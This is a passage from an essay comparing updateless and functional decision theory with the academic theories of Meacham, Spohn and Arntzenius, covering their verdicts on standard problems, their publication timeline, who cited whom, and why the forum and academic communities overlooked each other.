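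In the table, "stated" marks a verdict that the rule's author gives. The last column lists the UDT components that would lead an agent who follows Arntzenius to UDT's answer. Causal cohesion already ranks strategies by a fixed prior, so wherever it disagrees with UDT, the missing component is logical dependence. Under Spohn's rule, agents who decide late reason much like CDT agents. An early decision can replace logical dependence only if it comes soon enough to influence the prediction or the copy.

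| Problem | UDT | Evidential cohesion | Causal cohesion | Arntzenius | Spohn | Components needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, prediction before birth | One box | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes | Logical dependence |
| Counterfactual Mugging | Pay | Pay | Early: pay. Literal: refuse | Refuse | Pay if she decided before the prediction, otherwise refuse | Fixed prior and logical dependence |
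| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | Cooperate | Cooperate | Early: cooperate if probably the original. Literal: defect | Defect | Cooperate if she decided before the copying, otherwise defect | Logical dependence |
| Absent-minded driver with a die | Continue with probability 2/3 (stated) | Continue with probability 2/3 | Continue with probability 2/3 | Have credence 2/3 in continuing | Continue with probability 2/3 if she decides at the start; no rule at an exit | Strategy evaluation |
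| Transparent boxes | One box | One box (stated) | Early: one box. Literal: both | Both boxes (stated) | One box if committed before the prediction, otherwise both | Fixed prior and logical dependence |
| Toxin puzzle | Drink | Drink | Early: drink. Literal: don't drink | Don't drink | Drink if she decides before midnight, but not if she decides at noon (stated) | Fixed prior and logical dependence |
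| Yankees bets | Yankees | Yankees | Yankees | Red Sox after "you will win"; credence 1/3 in the Yankees after "you will lose" | Yankees if she decides before the announcement; otherwise it depends on what she thinks the predictor expected | Fixed prior |

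## Who published first and what each side knew of the other

UDT and the evidential version of Meacham's theory give the same answers to all seven of these problems. Meacham and Dai wrote down their proposals within three months of each other in 2009, Meacham in an academic paper and Dai on an internet forum, and neither mentioned the other. Spohn began defending one-boxing in 2003.

### The order of events

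Dai published first, in a 2009 post, followed by Meacham's article in 2010 and Spohn's in 2012. Talks, drafts and submission dates give a different order. Spohn says in a footnote that he presented a first version of his paper in April 2003, at a conference for the philosopher Karel Lambert's 75th birthday. Sylvester Kollin, who has compared the academic theories with the forum's, points out that the journal received Spohn's article in 2008, according to the printed version. Most of the forum dates below come from the *Timeline of decision theory*, which Issa Rice began.

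| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1999 | Dai posts an early precursor of UDT to a mailing list |
| April 2003 | Spohn presents his argument for one-boxing in Irvine, California |
| 2003 | Spohn publishes his article on dependency equilibria |
| March 2006 | Dai sends the mailing list what he later calls "a 2006 proto-UDT" |
| February 2007 | Arntzenius submits *No Regrets*, which appears in print in 2008 |
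| 2008 | The journal *Synthese* receives Spohn's paper |
| 19 March 2009 | Nesov posts *Counterfactual Mugging* |
| 20 May 2009 | Meacham dates a draft of *Binding and Its Consequences* |
| 13 August 2009 | Dai posts *Towards a New Decision Theory* |
| February 2010 | Dai posts the corrected version, UDT1.1 |
| 2010 | Meacham's article appears in *Philosophical Studies* |
| 2012 | Spohn's article appears in *Synthese* |

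So Spohn had his argument well before Dai's post, and he had published part of it by then. In his 2003 article, the agent can already place her decision early enough to influence the prediction.

Meacham's draft is twelve weeks older than Dai's post. It already contains the formulas for initial and current utilities, under the name "committal decision theory", but not yet the global version, which assigns a strategy to every possible agent.

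Dai's theory also had a longer history. His 1999 note was about how likely an observer is to have a given experience, so it was only distantly related to choice. His 2006 message, "proper behavior for a mathematical substructure", was more closely related to choice and came three years before Meacham's draft.

Other people were working on similar ideas. Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, which the later papers on FDT describe as a forerunner, came out in May 2006. In 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran blogged about a procedure devised by Joshua Von Korff, under which an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes when a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares later presented the same two verdicts as a main advantage of FDT.

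### Who cited whom

Meacham knew Arntzenius's work. In the draft, he takes the Yankees bets from *No Regrets*, argues against the paper on Eve that Arntzenius wrote with Elga and Hawthorne, and thanks Arntzenius for comments. His list of 17 references includes McClennen, Gauthier and Michael Bratman, whose theories of planning he compares with his own, but nothing by Spohn or from the forum.

When Spohn sets out his central idea, he doesn't cite Meacham or the forum. He starts from older work by Ellery Eells on common causes, Kavka on the toxin puzzle and Judea Pearl on causal graphs. In a footnote, he says that philosophers neglected his first account of CDT, which he published in German in the 1970s, and that Meek and Glymour's 1994 account is very close to it.

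Meacham and Spohn may still have come across each other's papers in 2009. Drafts of both are in the same University of Michigan web folder, "2fef", which apparently stands for the second Formal Epistemology Festival. Neither draft mentions the event, and Spohn's is undated. Even if both men attended, neither could have got his main idea there, because Spohn had presented his in 2003 and Meacham's draft already contained his formulas.

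It is harder to show that Dai and Meacham worked independently. Forum posts rarely include reference lists, so the lack of a citation proves little. Dai later said he thought he had once come across Meacham's 2010 article and Spohn's 2012 article and forgotten them, but both appeared after his first post. Those dates and the 2006 message make independent discovery the most likely explanation.

The two sides drew on some of the same literature. Seven of the 17 works in Meacham's reference list also appear in Yudkowsky and Soares's from 2017, including Nozick's article on Newcomb's problem, Gibbard and Harper's paper and Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994). When Dai wrote about the absent-minded driver in September 2009, he cited a 1997 academic paper containing an idea similar to updateless choice, though he recalled that its authors didn't like the idea.

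### How the papers on FDT credit the philosophers

Yudkowsky and Soares write that many people have explored "ideas reminiscent of FDT" and name Spohn, Meacham, Yudkowsky, Dai, Drescher and Gauthier. They single out Joyce as an influence because they borrow one of his theorems, about when an agent's preferences fit an expected-utility formula. They don't say which of Spohn's or Meacham's ideas resemble theirs, or how closely.

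Levinstein and Soares make a similar acknowledgement in the 2017 conference version of their paper, which *The Journal of Philosophy* published in May 2020. They call FDT a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's, and add that Spohn, Meacham, Gauthier and others had proposed related ideas. They say that FDT grew largely out of unpublished conversations, so the citations can't fully show who influenced whom.

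Spohn also comes up in connection with one of their examples, Death on Olympus. Death has predicted where the agent will go and will wait for her there. She can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo | Death is on Olympus |
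|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Go to Aleppo | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Standard CDT rules out climbing because it yields less than going to either city, wherever Death is. An FDT agent expects Death to be wherever she goes, so she climbs and gets 500 instead of 0. Levinstein and Soares claim that every version of CDT forbids the climb, except possibly Spohn's "very non-standard version". They don't work out what his version recommends, but on his account she should climb only if she decides before Death makes his prediction.

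Neither paper credits Arntzenius with an idea that led to FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares cite him for two criticisms of the standard theories: that a CDT agent would choose to stop following CDT in future problems, and that an EDT agent can expect to be harmed by information. They also reject a remedy they attribute to him, in which the man in Damascus uses a source of randomness that Death can predict but the man can't. This attribution is wrong, because Arntzenius's mixed decisions don't involve random devices.

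Levinstein and Soares describe his view more accurately. They note that, on this view, CDT tells the man what to believe about his choice but not which city to choose. They still have the man toss a mental coin. They argue that someone who is 50.05 per cent confident of staying should stay about that often, because otherwise his credences would be badly calibrated.

According to a passage quoted in the *Timeline of decision theory*, Gauthier advocated choosing whole policies; Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne applied the idea to a problem with infinitely many choices; and Meacham proposed a procedure similar to Dai's. This gives Arntzenius and his co-authors too much credit, because they recommended a policy to Eve only if she could bind herself to it.

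### Kollin and Dai compare the theories

Some years after these papers, Dai wrote on LessWrong that he found it curious that academics had neither adopted nor rediscovered his ideas, and suggested that academia had blind spots. Kollin objected that similar ideas had been in the academic literature since the early 1990s, and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covered McClennen's resolute choice. He added that academics might ask how big LessWrong's blind spots were. The forum's page *All of SMK's Comments + Replies*, which uses Kollin's initials, lists Dai as the author of the replies to him.

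Kollin matched the theories as follows:

- The causal version of cohesive decision theory is basically updateless CDT.
- The evidential version is basically updateless EDT.
- A cohesive theory built on Spohn's version of CDT is basically a causal form of UDT or FDT.

He kept resolute choice separate because it is much more permissive, and doesn't tell an agent to maximise expected utility by her prior.

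Dai agreed about Meacham. He had only skimmed Spohn's paper, which he found long and dense. He hadn't seen anything in it like an agent who thinks of herself as an algorithm, but he was willing to take Kollin's word for it. He added that UDT as he first described it was evidential, and that he and Yudkowsky, who leaned towards a causal version, had long disagreed about this.

The third match is the weakest. Adding Meacham's strategies and initial credences to Spohn's theory would remove the updating but not add logical dependence, so the combination matches FDT only when the agent settles on her strategy early enough for the predictor to detect it. If Dai's original theory was evidential, Meacham's evidential version is closer to it than anything built on Spohn's theory.

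Dai's main defence was that no academic paper had combined all the parts of updateless decision theory. He said he was the first to explicitly combine updateless choice with the view of an agent as an algorithm, though others on the forum had already hinted at it. As evidence, he pointed out that Soares and Levinstein had searched the literature and would have told him about a close match, and that their paper's reviewers hadn't made them use the name of an existing theory. This evidence is indirect, but it is consistent with Meacham's and Spohn's theories, neither of which includes logical dependence.

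*Updateless decision theory and logical decision theory*, an answer on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the stronger claim that resolute choice seems to have anticipated the key ideas of UDT, and Spohn's theory those of logical decision theory, a family that includes FDT. The dates support this, but the ideas match only partly, because a resolute chooser needs to have made a plan and Spohn's agent needs to have made a decision.

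### Why each side overlooked the other

Kollin thinks the academics were silent mainly because nobody had published a paper on UDT or stated it rigorously enough. He quotes the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who said in a podcast interview that writers on functional, timeless and updateless decision theory had not matched "the level of precision and rigor" of the work on CDT and EDT. She wasn't sure whether they had a real competitor or "just some intriguing ideas" that might one day lead to one.

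Dai largely accepted this. He said that he and others could not find a rigorous formulation of UDT without serious open problems, and that he now saw it as a promising research direction rather than a good decision theory. He also disliked writing academic papers, and once FDT was in print, it seemed close enough to his own theory. He recalled that people on the forum had been excited at first because UDT seemed to solve many problems at once, but they kept finding new problems with no clear fix.

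A lack of rigour can't be the whole explanation, because Meacham's theory has an explicit formula and was peer-reviewed, yet Kollin doubts that philosophers discuss it much either. He suggests this is because Meacham uses it mainly as a counterexample and discusses its independent interest in a footnote. The paper is also about binding, so a reader looking for a new decision theory would have little reason to open it.

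The forum's writers had similar difficulty finding the academic versions of their ideas. They would have had to connect a paper on binding, a paper on causal graphs and the older work on resolute choice, none of which uses the word "updateless". The *Timeline of decision theory*, which concentrates on updateless theories and their relatives, has no entry for Meacham, Spohn or Arntzenius, though its list of things still to add includes "Something about Spohn".

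Philosophers may also have considered the central idea and rejected it. Kollin believes most of them think resolute choice is irrational or makes no sense, at least as a rule based on preference. He says the academics who did comment on the forum's theories were mostly critical, although he counts the publication of Levinstein and Soares's paper as a notable exception. He himself has seen no good case for paying in Counterfactual Mugging. Dai answered that he wasn't sure he would pay either, but was more confident that people should build AI systems that do. Kollin replied that these are separate questions, since it might make sense to build an agent that follows a rule even if the rule is not a correct account of rational choice.

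The two groups have had more contact since then. Greene discussed Meacham's theory and FDT together in 2018, and MacDermott and colleagues noted in 2023 that one version of FDT resembles Spohn's theory. In 2024 Levinstein, who co-wrote the journal paper on FDT, discussed Meacham's cohesive decision theory in a paper with Isaacs.
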